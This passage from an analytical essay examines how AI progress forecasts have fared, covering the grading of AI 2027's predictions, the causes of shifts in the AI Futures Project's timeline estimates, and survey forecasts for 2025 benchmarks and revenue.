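The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so by mid-2025 it had covered only 2.5 of the 13 points that the story predicted.

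The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the individual ones. They sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Without categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, so that mean gives the subject nearly half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly preferred categories because they are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be. But the result still depends on how they group the predictions, just as weighting scenarios equally gives results that depend on how the scenarios are grouped.

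The comparison also depends on which prediction counts as the original one. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph that the team had published with AI 2027.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that it was so low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks AI makes research 1.3 times as fast today and predicts 1.6 times in a year. A year later, she thinks the speedup is 1.35 but was only 1.1 at the start. Measured from her original estimate of the starting level, uplift has risen by 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, a pace of 17%, which shows how far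 uplift is behind her forecast. Its actual growth over the year is measured from her revised estimate, which gives a rise of 0.25 and a pace of 83%.

The team turns the grade into a date by dividing the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace. AI 2027 places automated coding about 1.75 years after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 2.7 years, until late 2027. Superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

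In August 2026, the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario at 70–90% and used 75% to calculate dates, which puts automated coding in mid-2027. Part of the rise may come from changes in the grading. The team dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench one. It also began grading uplift separately for public AI systems and those that companies use internally.

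The grade has a weakness, because the people who wrote the predictions also chose which ones to count and how to group them. They published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so others can redo the calculation. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test influential models in this way.

The qualitative predictions are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace, but admitted that some were already true when they published the story. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. In the story, China merges its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, but the team found no sign of that.

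The grade measures how quickly the world is moving along the single scenario in AI 2027, so even a perfect grade would not show that the forecasters' probabilities were good. Someone who gave the scenario a 5% chance would get the same 65% as someone who gave it a 50% chance. Dividing by the pace also assumes that the pace stays constant, but the scenario's later events depend on AI accelerating its own development, which the 2025 results barely test.

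A clearer test is due at the end of 2026, but the two models give different forecasts for it. The 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by then in a typical run of the old model at AI 2027's speed, and about a year in a run of the new model set to the same speed. A measurement of three weeks would therefore put AI 2027 on schedule according to the old model but far behind according to the new one. There may be no reliable measurement, because building long tasks and timing people on them is expensive.

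### Why the authors' dates moved

The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier since AI 2027 appeared. The forecasters could have changed a date because they reconsidered an input or rebuilt the model, so a change reflects a comparison with events only if they made it in response to events they hadn't expected.

Most of the move to later dates came from rebuilding. With Lifland's median inputs, the AI 2027 model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The team's breakdown of the five years can be sorted like this:

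| Change | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | about 0.4 years | New inputs |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year | New inputs |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | about 2 years | New structure |
| Experiments need computing power | about 1 year | New structure |

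New data account for about an eighth of the change. The fourth row includes the fix for the interpolation error in the old code. If the team had compared its old model only with the time horizons measured in 2025, it would have found a small miss and might have kept a structure that it now thinks was off by three years. AI had so little effect on research in 2025 that both structures fit, so a good short-term match can't rule out this kind of error.

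By April 2026 the dates had moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. The model kept essentially the same structure, but the update used revised METR measurements and results for three new AI systems, which continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

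Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change accounts for about six months of the shift. He made this judgement in response to new evidence, but it does not follow from any measurement, and someone equally impressed might have kept the threshold at three years.

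In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to move that way, but he left his median unchanged. If he expected to move it earlier, he should have done so at once. The reasons the group gave for the revision in April were based mostly on public data, so his private information may have had little to do with it.

In August the medians moved only slightly earlier, although the model changed a great deal. The team added two alternatives to time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI. Each forecaster now weights the three methods and combines them in a mixture. In a simplified version of the uplift method, the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

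Months to an Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates that today's uplift (U₀) is 2, that an Automated Coder would give an uplift (U₁) of 20, and that the doubling time (d) is 5 months, which gives a result of about 21 months. The result is very sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and that would give 44 months. A survey of Anthropic's staff found an uplift of 4, which would give 13 months.

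The evidence on the doubling time is weak too. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, but the first value is a median from heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to other researchers.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods, which also share the same projections of computing power. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but admits it may have been biased, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an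 Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption the team had previously left unclear. If governments or companies slow development, a late Automated Coder will no longer count against the forecast, and critics will have to argue about how long it would have taken without the slowdown.

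In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader of the August update quoted the uplift method's figures from Kokotajlo's forecast page. They give a median arrival date of October 2027 for an Automated Coder, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. If no Automated Coder exists by the end of November 2026, only about a tenth of that distribution will have been ruled out. The evidence against the method would be much stronger if there were still none by mid-2031.

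When a model's inputs are stated, critics can find errors in them years before the milestone it forecasts. A comment under a copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Astral Codex Ten's review of the models by Cotra and Davidson. According to the review, the models predicted spending and hardware prices well, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one. Cotra had said she was least sure of her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she based mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task where progress was slower than at the frontier.

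### Forecasts made without a model

People who simply state a number leave less to inspect, but they can forecast many quantities that resolve soon. In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
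|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

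The benchmark forecasts were very close to the actual results, except on Cybench. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing Cybench trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and a low starting figure explains about half of that error on a logarithmic scale. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median answer implied growth of 3.4 times from the survey's figure, and actual growth in 2025 was about 4.8 times. The final error therefore makes the respondents' misjudgment of growth look much larger than it was.

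Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomous AI. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If OpenAI had left the weapons rating unchanged, the score would have been 0.12. Three related decisions by one company are far too few to judge the respondents' calibration.

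Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) presents her forecasts for 2026 in a format better suited to testing calibration. In each of five areas, such as mathematics and video, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But even then there is a 26% chance that it will manage three or fewer of the easier tasks, so she would need several years of such forecasts to learn much about her calibration.

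Short-term accuracy may also be a poor guide to long-term accuracy. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave later dates forecast the 2025 results slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter, and so differ by decades in their long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's scenario questions are closer to what policymakers want to know, but they ask about the end of 2030, so nobody can score them until then.
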